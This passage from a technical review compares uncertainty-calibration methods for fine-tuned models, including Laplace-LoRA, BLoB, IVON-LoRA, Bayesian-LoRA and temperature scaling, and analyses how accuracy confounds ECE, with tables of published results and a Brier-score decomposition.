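Training on a different set of science questions made little difference to the calibration of ordinary LoRA. Its ECE on ARC-Challenge was 18.3% after training on ARC-Easy and 17.2% after training on ARC-Challenge itself, and the two figures for SciQ are equally close. The shift made a much larger difference for EUA-Cal, whose ECE on ARC-Challenge was 9.3% after training on ARC-Easy and 3.6% after training on ARC-Challenge.

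On both ARC sets, the best anchor was the pretrained Llama 3 itself. This fits the idea that pretrained models have useful confidence that fine-tuning destroys. But LoRA kept all the pretrained weights frozen and still lost that confidence, so the anchor must have done something that freezing the weights did not. EUA-Cal also works without LoRA. When every weight of an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned, EUA-Cal lowered its ECE on CIFAR-100 from 9.6% to 0.9%, with almost no change in accuracy.

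## What does a Laplace approximation add to low-rank adapters?

The Llama models fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA predicted every answer with near-total confidence. Each used a single set of adapter weights, although a few thousand training questions can't determine millions of weights, and many other sets would fit the questions about as well. Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, leaves the trained adapter unchanged, uses a Laplace approximation to work out which other sets are plausible, and averages the model's predictions over them. The averaged prediction is less confident where those predictions differ.

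### A Gaussian around the trained weights

Training is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives a probability to every possible setting $\theta$ of the adapter weights, given the training questions $X$ and their answers $y$:

$$P(\theta \mid X, y) \propto P(y \mid X, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The first factor is the probability that a model with those weights gives to the training answers. The second, the prior, is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight. An adapter whose weights are all zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so the prior favours adapters that change it little.

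Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for 6 million weights, the size of a rank-8 adapter for Llama 2 7B. The Laplace approximation fits a parabola to the logarithm of the product at the trained weights $\hat\theta$. This makes the distribution a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance

$$\Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The matrix $F$ describes how quickly the fit to the training answers worsens as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly, and its variance stays at the prior's $1/\lambda$ in directions that don't affect the fit.

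The approximation assumes that $\hat\theta$ maximizes the product of the likelihood and the prior. But Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay, which usually plays the role of a Gaussian prior, so the prior affects the width of their Gaussian but not its centre. Unlike weight interpolation, the method doesn't move the model back towards its pretrained state.

$F$ is the Fisher information, which depends on the model's gradients and predicted probabilities. With two possible answers, each training question contributes to $F$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This factor is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and about 0.001 when one has a probability of 99.9%. An adapter that gives its training answers probabilities near 1 therefore tends to have little curvature and a wide Gaussian, so the method can make its largest corrections where overfitting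 was worst.

The full matrix would have 6 million rows and columns, or 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues treat $A$ and $B$ as separate layers and ignore interactions between layers. They approximate each layer's block of $F$ by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a rank-8 adapter on a layer of width 4,096, one matrix is 8 by 8. The other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the weight matrix that LoRA avoids training, so they store only a low-rank approximation to it and update the approximation one example at a time.

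Keeping only the diagonal of $F$ takes less computation but ignores all correlations between weights. Yang and colleagues got no consistent improvement that way. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*. Over six question sets, the diagonal version raised average ECE from 18.7% to 19.9% and lowered accuracy by three points, while the Kronecker version lowered ECE to 8.2%.

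### Setting the prior from the training data

The remaining choice is $\lambda$. A natural criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training answers averaged over all adapters that the prior allows. Under the Laplace approximation its logarithm is

$$\log P(y \mid X) \approx \log P(y \mid X, \hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat\theta\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{\lambda}\right)$$

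where $f_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. The first term doesn't depend on $\lambda$. The second favours a small $\lambda$, because a tight prior makes the trained weights improbable. The third favours a large one, because a wide prior spreads its probability over adapters that the data then rule out. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda\,\|\hat\theta\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{f_i}{f_i + \lambda}$$

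The right-hand side roughly counts the directions in weight space that the training data determine. Everything in the equation comes from the training set, so the method needs no validation data. Temperature scaling does need validation data, because an overfitted adapter gets nearly every training question right, and a temperature fitted to those questions would raise its confidence.

This matters most for small datasets. When Yang and colleagues held back 20% of the training questions for validation, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.9% on ARC-Challenge and from 78.7% to 77.7% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. However, the runs with and without a validation set also stopped training at different points.

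### From uncertain weights to lower confidence

Yang and colleagues could draw adapters from the Gaussian and run the model with each, but earlier work had found that a linear approximation usually predicts better. They treat the logits as a linear function of small changes in the weights:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

$J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the logits for input $x$ with respect to the adapter weights. The logits also have a Gaussian distribution, with the trained model's logits as its mean and $\Lambda(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$ as its covariance. The last step is to draw many sets of logits from this distribution, apply the softmax to each and average the probabilities.

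With two options, a standard shortcut called the probit approximation shows what the averaging does. If the trained model's logits differ by $m$ and the difference has variance $s^2$, the confidence is about

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}}$$

Suppose the gap is 4, which would normally give a confidence of 98%. A variance of 1 lowers it to 97%, and a variance of 16 lowers it to 81%. The square root acts as a temperature, 1.2 in the first case and 2.7 in the second, so the method is temperature scaling with a different temperature for each question. If the variance were the same for every question, a single well-chosen temperature could do the same thing.

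The variance of the logit gap differs between questions because they depend on different weights. Take an adapter with two weights, $\lambda = 1$, and curvature of 15 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The weights' variances are 1/16 and 1. If a question's logit gap has a derivative of 4 with respect to the first weight and 0 with respect to the second, its variance is 4² × 1/16 = 1. If the derivatives are swapped, the variance is 4² × 1 = 16. The model should be less sure in the second case because the training data did not constrain the second weight.

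Unfamiliar questions may not depend on such weights, however. The Gaussian covers only the adapter weights and treats the frozen network as certain. If fine-tuning gives a law question much the same internal representation as a science question, as He and colleagues suspected for RoBERTa on tweets, the derivatives of the model's output with respect to the adapter weights will also be similar. The variance will then stay low even if the model knows little about law.

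The probit formula also has a weakness when there are more than two options, because its general form divides each logit by a factor based on its own variance and ignores how the logits vary together. Suppose two options have logits of 4 and 0, each with a variance of 16, and the logits always rise and fall by the same amount. The gap between them is then always 4, so confidence in the first option should stay at 98%, but the formula lowers it to 81%. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of averaging on six question sets. Sampling with the full covariance always gave the highest accuracy and was among the best on NLL, while the probit formula sometimes did worse.

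### Computational cost

Yang and colleagues found that the Laplace approximation increased memory use by 1–4% and training time by 2–14%. They estimated the curvature ten times in each run, though once would be enough, and said a single estimate would add about 1% to training time.

Prediction takes more computation because the linear approximation needs the derivatives of the answer logits with respect to all the adapter weights. Lin and colleagues found that full Laplace-LoRA took 4.4 times as long as plain LoRA to answer questions. A last-layer version, which applies the Gaussian only to the adapter on the output layer, took 1.9 times as long.

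Cong and colleagues object that the method also needs another pass through the training data, which may no longer be available. They add that computing the derivatives could be impractical for free text. For an adapter with 6 million weights, a multiple-choice question with four options needs the derivatives of four logits with respect to every weight, or 24 million numbers. Predicting one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 would need 192 billion.

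### Six unfamiliar question sets

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA and tested it on six other datasets. Two of them, ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, contain similar science questions. The other four cover computer science, engineering, law and health, and come from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam of academic and professional knowledge.

They compared Laplace-LoRA with three other ways of averaging predictions. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the adapter and averages ten passes. A checkpoint ensemble averages the last three saved versions of one adapter, and a deep ensemble averages three separately trained adapters. In the first run, they used no validation data and stopped training after 5,000 steps. The table gives ECE in percent for each of the six datasets, followed by the averages.

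| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health | Mean ECE | Mean accuracy | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 22.2 | 15.8 | 34.2 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 30.0 | 52.4 | 1.77 |
| Dropout | 21.4 | 15.5 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 29.5 | 52.1 | 1.73 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 17.7 | 12.1 | 29.1 | 32.5 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 25.4 | 51.8 | 1.46 |
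| Deep ensemble | 18.5 | 13.4 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 32.7 | 31.0 | 26.3 | 52.7 | 1.62 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 21.3 | 14.8 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 33.6 | 33.5 | 28.9 | 52.7 | 1.73 |
| Full Laplace | 8.8 | 6.2 | 15.8 | 25.5 | 24.7 | 17.9 | 16.5 | 53.1 | 1.30 |

Full Laplace nearly halved the average ECE, a much larger reduction than any other method achieved. Accuracy changed by less than a point, so almost all of the gain is in calibration. But the model was still far from well calibrated on the MMLU subjects. Giving each of four options a probability of 25% would produce an NLL of 1.39. Plain LoRA had a higher, and therefore worse, NLL than that on all four subjects, and full Laplace still did on engineering (1.58), law (1.74) and health (1.50).

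### Comparison with temperature scaling

In the second run, Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training questions, kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and used the held-out questions to fit both the temperature and the prior. The columns are the same as before.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health | Mean ECE | Mean accuracy | Mean NLL |
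|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 12.2 | 8.6 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 28.4 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 53.0 | 1.29 |
| Dropout | 12.9 | 7.7 | 22.8 | 19.6 | 28.5 | 22.6 | 19.0 | 53.1 | 1.28 |
| Checkpoint ensemble | 7.1 | 3.5 | 17.4 | 15.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 52.8 | 1.19 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4 | 6.3 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 | 14.7 | 53.0 | 1.20 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 6.5 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 11.3 | 52.6 | 1.15 |
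| Full Laplace | 5.5 | 3.1 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 | 12.9 | 53.0 | 1.17 |

Plain LoRA's average ECE fell from 30.0% in the first run to 19.2% in the second with almost no change in accuracy, and its NLL of 1.29 matched that of full Laplace in the first run. Choosing a better point to stop training therefore gave much of the improvement that the Laplace approximation had given. The first run shows how much the method helps when the stopping point can't be chosen, which is the case Yang and colleagues had in mind, but it overstates the gain for anyone who has validation data.

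The gain over temperature scaling is even smaller. Full Laplace was 1.8 points better on average but slightly worse on law and health. The temperature-scaled model's ECE also varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 6.0 points depending on the set. Both Laplace versions have a standard deviation of zero on every shifted set, which can't reflect real variation between training runs, so it is unclear how reliable their lead is.

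If the logit variance rose on unfamiliar questions, Laplace's lead over temperature scaling should grow as the questions became less familiar. Full Laplace's lead instead shrank from 3.7 points on OpenBookQA itself (3.5% against 7.2%) to 1.0 on the four MMLU subjects. The last-layer version fits this prediction better, since its lead grew from 1.8 points to 4.1.

Last-layer Laplace did best here, although it barely helped in the first run. The checkpoint was different this time, and $\lambda$ was chosen using held-out questions instead of marginal likelihood. The change in how $\lambda$ was chosen seems the more likely cause, since a Gaussian that is too narrow has little effect on confidence. If so, the width of the Gaussian may matter more than the number of layers it covers, and marginal likelihood is not always a reliable way to set that width.

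Full Laplace had a clearer lead on familiar data. Its ECE averaged 4.8% across the six question sets that Yang and colleagues trained on, compared with 6.4% for temperature scaling and 18.0% for plain LoRA. Its lead was less consistent with other models. On Mistral 7B, it had the best NLL on all six sets but the best ECE on only three. With LoRA on RoBERTa-base and no validation data, dropout had a lower ECE than Laplace on three of six classification tasks, including CoLA (1.2% against 5.0%).

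### Learning the uncertainty during training

Several later methods learn a distribution over adapters while training instead of adding one afterwards. BLoB, a 2024 method, learns a mean and a variance for every entry of $A$ and leaves $B$ an ordinary matrix. Cong and colleagues propose IVON-LoRA, which replaces the usual optimiser, AdamW, with one called IVON. It looks for a Gaussian $q$ over the adapter weights that minimises

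$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}[\ell(\theta)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual training loss, $p$ is the prior, and the KL term measures how far $q$ has moved from $p$. $\lambda$ has a different meaning from before and acts like the number of training examples. At each step, IVON computes the gradient at weights sampled from $q$, which favours adapters that still work when their weights change slightly. The variances take almost no extra computation, because they come from quantities that the optimiser already tracks to set its step sizes. After training, Cong and colleagues set the 10% of weights with the highest variance to zero.

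They tested the methods on Llama 3.2 3B with six question sets, each time training and testing on the same set. The table shows averages over the six, with accuracy and ECE in percent.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Full Laplace | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

According to the abstract, IVON-LoRA outperforms Laplace-LoRA and BLoB, but the table supports this only for accuracy, since Laplace-LoRA and BLoB had lower ECE and NLL. IVON-LoRA has the advantage that its mean weights can be used alone, like an ordinary adapter, with no extra overhead. Used this way, they reached an accuracy of 80.8% and an ECE of 13.3%.

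In one case, Laplace-LoRA made calibration worse, raising ECE on ARC-Easy from 10.5% to 15.1% even though NLL improved from 1.03 to 0.45. Overconfidence can't contribute more to ECE than the error rate, which was 12.1%, so at least 3 points must come from underconfidence. The Gaussian posterior was apparently too wide for this dataset. With the larger Llama 2 7B, Yang and colleagues had found that Laplace-LoRA lowered ECE on ARC-Easy from 13.4% to 5.4%.

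### Adding noise without training

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, add random noise to $A$ in a finished adapter, without the curvature estimate or the special training. They scale the noise so that each direction in which the adapter can change the layer's output gets the same amount. A single number $\sigma$ sets the noise level for the whole network. A binary search finds the largest $\sigma$ that changes the NLL on familiar data, such as the training questions, by no more than a set tolerance, 0.3% by default. At test time, the model averages its predictions over ten random draws of the noise.

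Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this search is equivalent to a form of variational inference, the approach behind BLoB and IVON-LoRA. They report better uncertainty estimates overall than existing Bayesian adapters. They also say that an overfitted adapter can usually be given a larger tolerance. A relative limit is strict for such an adapter because its NLL is very low. For example, 0.3% of an NLL of 0.01 is only 0.00003.

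The simplicity is a drawback for unfamiliar inputs. If $h$ is the vector entering a layer, the noise in each output direction has variance $\sigma^2\|h\|^2$, which depends on the length of $h$ and not on whether the training data contained anything like it. An unfamiliar question gets more noise only if it produces longer vectors or if later layers amplify the noise. Laplace-LoRA's covariance at least contains information about which directions the training data covered.

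### Bayesian-LoRA on the same shift test

Lin and colleagues' method, Bayesian-LoRA, makes both $A$ and $B$ random. Each is generated from a 9-by-9 matrix whose distribution is learned during training, with some noise added. The objective again rewards fitting the answers and penalises moving away from a prior. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as with plain LoRA, and answering a question with four random draws takes 2.8 times as long.

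They repeated the test from OpenBookQA to ARC and MMLU with Llama 2 7B. The table gives ECE in percent, with the Laplace results from the second run by Yang and colleagues.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-LoRA | 8.1 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 20.4 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| BLoB | 9.6 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.3 | 16.4 | 15.3 |
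| Full Laplace | 5.5 | 3.1 | 14.5 | 12.8 | 23.9 | 17.6 | 12.9 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 6.5 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 11.3 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that Laplace-LoRA is best on familiar data and under small shifts, and that Bayesian-LoRA is best on three of the four larger shifts. They explain this by saying that corrections made after training learn a fixed rescaling, which no longer fits when the data change a lot. That describes temperature scaling well but not Laplace-LoRA, which rescales each question differently.

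Bayesian-LoRA's lead on three of the four larger shifts also depends on a mismatch in the paper's table. The figures for the older methods match those Yang and colleagues published, but they come from two different runs. The ECE for full Laplace is from the second run, while the ECEs for plain LoRA and last-layer Laplace are from the first, in which both did much worse. For law, the table lists last-layer Laplace at 33.6%, compared with 15.7% in the second run. With the second run's figures, Bayesian-LoRA leads on only two of the four larger shifts, and last-layer Laplace has the lowest average ECE.

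Bayesian-LoRA still had the best average accuracy under shift (53.5%) and average NLL (1.12), though last-layer Laplace was close, at 52.6% and 1.15. Bayesian-LoRA also used label smoothing, which Yang and colleagues did not use for the older methods. Label smoothing alone probably doesn't explain Bayesian-LoRA's lower ECE on OpenBookQA, because ECE there returned to 9.8%, the same as for plain LoRA, when Lin and colleagues shrank the learned distribution almost to a single point.

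Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on a harder dataset, the competition mathematics problems in MATH. Laplace-LoRA had the second-lowest ECE for both, at 7.1%, behind Bayesian-LoRA at 5.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 6.3% for the 30-billion-parameter one. Temperature scaling did little to lower ECE, leaving it at 10.7% and 8.9% respectively.

The results for BLoB conflict more sharply. Cong and colleagues found it better calibrated than Laplace-LoRA but less accurate. Lin and colleagues found it 1.5 points more accurate on familiar data and about equally well calibrated there, with an average ECE of 5.1% against 4.8% for Laplace-LoRA, but clearly worse calibrated under shift. The base models differ, which may explain some of the conflict. But every comparison comes from researchers whose own method was among those compared, and the later comparisons reuse the six question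 sets that Yang and colleagues chose.

A method's settings can affect calibration as much as the choice of method. Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of Bayesian-LoRA on WinoGrande-M, where the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two words. Four of the settings with the best trade-offs between accuracy, NLL and ECE had ECEs from 3.7% to 12.3%, and the most accurate of the four was the worst calibrated. Averaged over all six question sets, the ECEs of Bayesian-LoRA, BLoB and the two versions of Laplace-LoRA on familiar data were within 0.6 points of one another.

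## Is a calibration gain more than an accuracy gain?

Most of the comparisons so far judge calibration by ECE, but the methods often differ in accuracy too. ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a method can lower it by making the model right more often without changing its confidence. In the ViT-B/16 experiments of Oh and colleagues, CaRot had both the lowest ECE under shift and the highest accuracy of all the fine-tuning methods. These two results don't show how much of its calibration advantage would remain at equal accuracy.

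### How accuracy enters ECE

Adding up the gaps of all the groups, with their signs and weighted by size, gives the model's mean confidence minus its accuracy over the whole test set. ECE ignores the signs, so it is at least as large as that difference:

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \left|\,\overline{\text{conf}} - \text{acc}\,\right|$$

The two sides are equal when every group errs in the same direction. For two models that are overconfident in every group, the difference in ECE therefore has two parts:

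$$\Delta\text{ECE} = \Delta\overline{\text{conf}} - \Delta\text{acc}$$

Suppose a model has a mean confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 60%, so its ECE is 20%. A better training method might raise its accuracy to 70% at the same confidence, or temperature scaling might lower its confidence to 70% at the same accuracy. Either change halves the ECE.

The first change can be called an improvement in calibration, since the gap is smaller. But papers report accuracy and ECE as separate results, so a reader who sees both improve may count one change twice. The distinction also matters for choosing a method, because fitting a temperature takes almost no compute. Better calibration is a reason to adopt a new training method only if fitting a temperature could not produce the same gain.

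Higher accuracy can also hide a rise in confidence. On ImageNet itself, full fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 raised accuracy by 13 points and ECE only from 5.7% to 8.8%. If the fine-tuned model was overconfident in every group, its mean confidence was 90.4%. The zero-shot model's mean confidence was at most 74.0%, the sum of its accuracy and ECE. Confidence would then have risen by at least 16 points, most of it matched by the rise in accuracy.

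Accuracy and calibration do not always improve together. On Living-17, LP-FT was the most accurate of three methods on unfamiliar animals but the worst calibrated.

### The CLIP averages split in two

On the five shifted versions of ImageNet, fully fine-tuned ViT-B/16 had an average accuracy of 57.5% and an average ECE of 21.9%. By the same arithmetic, this implies a mean confidence of about 79.4% if the model was overconfident throughout. Averaging its weights with the zero-shot model's gave an accuracy of 62.4% and an ECE of 12.1%, which implies a mean confidence of about 74.5% under the same assumption. Only half of the 9.8-point fall in ECE therefore came from lower confidence, and the other half came from higher accuracy.

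The split varies between test sets. The table shows the changes in points after averaging.

| Test set | ECE | Accuracy | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | –6.0 | +1.0 | –4.9 |
| ImageNet-R | –4.2 | +7.1 | +2.9 |
| ImageNet-A | –14.9 | +7.9 | –7.0 |
| ImageNet Sketch | –11.5 | +4.1 | –7.5 |
| ObjectNet | –12.3 | +4.3 | –8.0 |
| Mean | –9.8 | +4.9 | –4.9 |

On ImageNet-V2, most of the calibration improvement comes from lower confidence. On ImageNet-R, higher accuracy accounts for all of it, and confidence apparently rose. The ImageNet-R row is the least certain because the averaged model's ECE there is only 7.4%, and some of that could be underconfidence, which would mean the model's confidence was lower than estimated.

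For LP-FT and FLYP, implied mean confidence rose by about a point after averaging, so their lower ECE came entirely from higher accuracy.

The zero-shot model's advantage over full fine-tuning comes almost entirely from its lower confidence. Its accuracy under shift was 58.4%, less than a point higher, while its ECE was 14.5 points lower. The published figures don't show whether the zero-shot model was overconfident or underconfident, but in either case its mean confidence was between 51.0% and 65.8%, far below the fully fine-tuned model's 79.4%.

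All these figures depend on the fine-tuned models being overconfident in every group. If some groups were underconfident, the true mean confidence was lower than accuracy plus ECE. Papers could resolve this by reporting each model's mean confidence with its ECE.

### Comparison at equal accuracy

Comparing equally accurate models avoids this assumption, and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP nearly allows such a comparison. Its ImageNet accuracy was between 76.2% and 76.3% after full fine-tuning, LP-FT and FLYP, and the three models' accuracies stayed within two points of one another on every shifted dataset. Their average ECEs under shift were 28.0%, 32.7% and 21.3%, respectively. Differences in accuracy can explain about one of the 11 points between LP-FT and FLYP, so the choice of method changed this network's confidence.

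The zero-shot ResNet-50 also had nearly the same average accuracy under shift as the fully fine-tuned model (42.5% against 42.0%), but it was 10 points more accurate on ImageNet-R and 12 points less accurate on ImageNet-V2. The fine-tuned model had a far higher ECE on both datasets, which is stronger evidence than the similar averages that the calibration gain is more than an accuracy gain.

Comparing models of equal accuracy has two limits. The models may be right on different images, some of which may be easier to be confident about. A difference in calibration also shows that their confidence differs, but not how. For example, a model whose logits are all twice too large can have the same accuracy and ECE as one that is overconfident only on sketches, but a temperature fitted on photographs would fix only the first.

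With enough models, researchers can adjust for accuracy statistically instead of comparing models that are equally accurate. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks pretrained on ImageNet. They used nine architectures and formed 172 pairs of a fine-tuning set and an unfamiliar test set from 36 datasets. To test whether a measure predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data better than accuracy on familiar data does, they fitted a straight line from familiar to unfamiliar accuracy for each pair and correlated the measure with the residuals. They recommend that comparisons of robustness always adjust for classification error. The same procedure could use ECE under shift as its outcome, but it needs many models with a range of accuracies, and the CLIP comparison has only a handful.

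They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few independent quantities that account for the variation in many measures. One factor mostly reflected ECE alone, and they conclude that calibration is largely independent of classification error. This is some evidence that differences in ECE between fine-tuned networks aren't usually just a result of differences in accuracy. The evidence is weaker for unfamiliar data, because nearly every measure taken on that data, including error, also shared a separate factor. NLL shared a factor with classification error, so a method that lowers NLL may have done little beyond raising accuracy.

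### What a single temperature removes

Fitting a temperature on familiar data puts every model's logits on a comparable scale, so any remaining difference is one this simple correction couldn't remove. Oh and colleagues did this for ViT-B/16, choosing each method's temperature to minimise ECE on ImageNet. The table gives percentages averaged over the five shifted sets. The implied confidence is again accuracy plus ECE.

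| Method | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Implied confidence before | Implied confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 57.5 | 21.9 | 12.6 | 79.4 | 70.1 |
| LP-FT | 59.9 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 74.6 | 69.7 |
| FLYP | 59.4 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 77.8 | 71.6 |
| Lipsum-FT | 61.0 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| CaRot | 62.6 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 70.5 | 71.9 |

(The zero-shot model is missing because its published row duplicates FLYP's. The figures fit the pattern of the other fine-tuned models, so they probably belong to FLYP.)

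Before scaling, the five methods' ECEs differed by up to 14 points. Afterwards they differed by at most 3.3 points, and most of that difference came from accuracy. LP-FT's ECE lead over full fine-tuning shrank from 7.2 points to 2.8, which is close to its 2.4-point lead in accuracy. CaRot was slightly more confident than plain fine-tuning after scaling, so its remaining 3.3-point ECE lead comes entirely from its higher accuracy.

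Without temperature scaling, CaRot's implied confidence is 70.5%, about the same as the plain fine-tuned model's after scaling. CaRot had the lower ECE because it classified more images correctly. Weight averaging roughly matched the scaled model's ECE while lowering confidence only about half as much as scaling did, because it also raised accuracy.

Scaling reduced ECE by almost the same amount under shift as on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning had an ECE of 8.8% on ImageNet before scaling, and its ECE under shift fell by 9.3 points. For LP-FT, the figures were 5.1% and 4.9 points, and for FLYP they were 6.4% and 6.2 points. Scaling removed the overconfidence that was already visible on ImageNet but not the part that the shift added.

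If confidence and accuracy match on familiar data, the overconfidence on unfamiliar data is the part of the fall in accuracy that confidence did not follow:

$$\overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{ood}} - \text{acc}_{\text{ood}} = (\text{acc}_{\text{id}} - \text{acc}_{\text{ood}}) - (\overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{id}} - \overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{ood}})$$

The fully fine-tuned model's accuracy fell by 24.0 points between ImageNet and the shifted sets. Its confidence on the shifted sets was 12.6 points higher than its accuracy, so confidence must have fallen by about 11.4 points, or 48% as much as accuracy. The same calculation gives 57% for LP-FT, 48% for FLYP, and 55% for both Lipsum-FT and CaRot. By this estimate, confidence fell roughly half as much as accuracy for all five methods.

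Kumar and colleagues' experiments with calibrated ensembles give a similar figure for quite different models. Their standard models lost 23.5 points of accuracy over 11 natural shifts, and their robust models, some of which came from methods unrelated to fine-tuning, lost 14.5. After temperature correction on familiar data, ECE under shift was 11.3% for the standard models and 6.8% for the robust ones, about half the accuracy loss in each case. Under shift, the robust models' ECE was 4.5 points lower and their accuracy 7.1 points higher, so their mean confidence was probably higher too. In some cases, though, Kumar and colleagues found that the standard model was more confident and less accurate than the robust one, even after the correction.

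A few differences between methods remain after temperature scaling. On sketches, LP-FT's ECE after scaling was 10.3%, against 14.1% for full fine-tuning, and accuracy explains only 1.2 of those 3.8 points. The figures for ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet also favor LP-FT, by about two points each, while those for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A favor full fine-tuning. Without repeated training runs, differences of this size could be chance.

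The ResNet-50 differences are more promising. Oh and colleagues published no temperature results for that network, but if temperature scaling removed the ImageNet part of the error there too, LP-FT would keep an ECE of about 22% under shift and FLYP about 16%, a real difference of about six points at nearly equal accuracy. This estimate is a guess, because it assumes that ResNet-50 follows a pattern seen in another architecture.

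The zero-shot model's calibration advantage remains uncertain. Its unscaled ECE is 5.2 points lower than the scaled fine-tuned model's, and accuracy accounts for only 0.9 of those points. But if the duplicated row belongs to the zero-shot model, that model's low ECE under shift would be partly due to its underconfidence on ImageNet.

There is less evidence for the language models. On RTE, which is familiar data, temperature scaling brought the calibration errors of RoBERTa's four fine-tuning methods to within about a point of one another.

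### Temperature fitted on unfamiliar data

Fitting a temperature on the unfamiliar test set requires labels from the new source, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for correction. If the best temperature is the same on the familiar and unfamiliar sources, the miscalibration came entirely from the scale of the logits. If it is higher on the unfamiliar source, as it was for Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa on Twitter and HellaSWAG, the model needs more correction there than a temperature fitted on familiar data provides. Any ECE that remains at the best temperature cannot be corrected by rescaling the logits with a single number.

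The diagnostic does not measure whether confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model might answer two-option questions from a new source with 95% confidence every time and get 60% right. A temperature of 7.3 lowers its confidence to 60% and brings ECE to zero, but the confidence is still the same for every answer, so it can't help identify the wrong ones.

### The Brier score

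The Brier score can register that failure. For each answer, it takes the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Allan Murphy showed in a meteorology journal in 1972 how to split such a score into parts. With $p$ for the confidence, $c$ for the share of correct answers at that confidence and $a$ for the overall accuracy, the mean score is

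$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p - \text{correct})^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{a(1-a) - \text{Var}(c)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The variance of $c$ is large when the model's answers are nearly certain to be correct at some confidence levels and are guesses at others. The table applies the formula to four invented models that answer two-option questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
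|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence on everything | 70% | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% confidence on everything | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% on half the questions, 50% on the rest, both correctly | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90% confidence on everything | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The second and third models have the same accuracy and an ECE of zero, but only the third separates easy questions from hard ones, so its refinement term is lower. The first and last models show that the split doesn't remove the confound, because raising accuracy from 70% to 90% at constant confidence eliminates the calibration term as well as ECE. Accuracy also confounds comparisons of refinement between models, although $a(1-a)$ is easy to compute and subtract. Estimating $c$ requires grouping predictions, so the two terms have some of ECE's weaknesses even though the total score doesn't.

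Oh and colleagues use this split in their theory but don't report Brier scores for their CLIP models. They claim a shared upper bound for classification error and calibration error under shift, which suggests that the two should improve together. The bound on classification error has the same right-hand side as their bound on calibration error, and its left-hand side is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ood}}\big[(h(x)-y)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ood}}\big[c(x)^2\big] - 1$$

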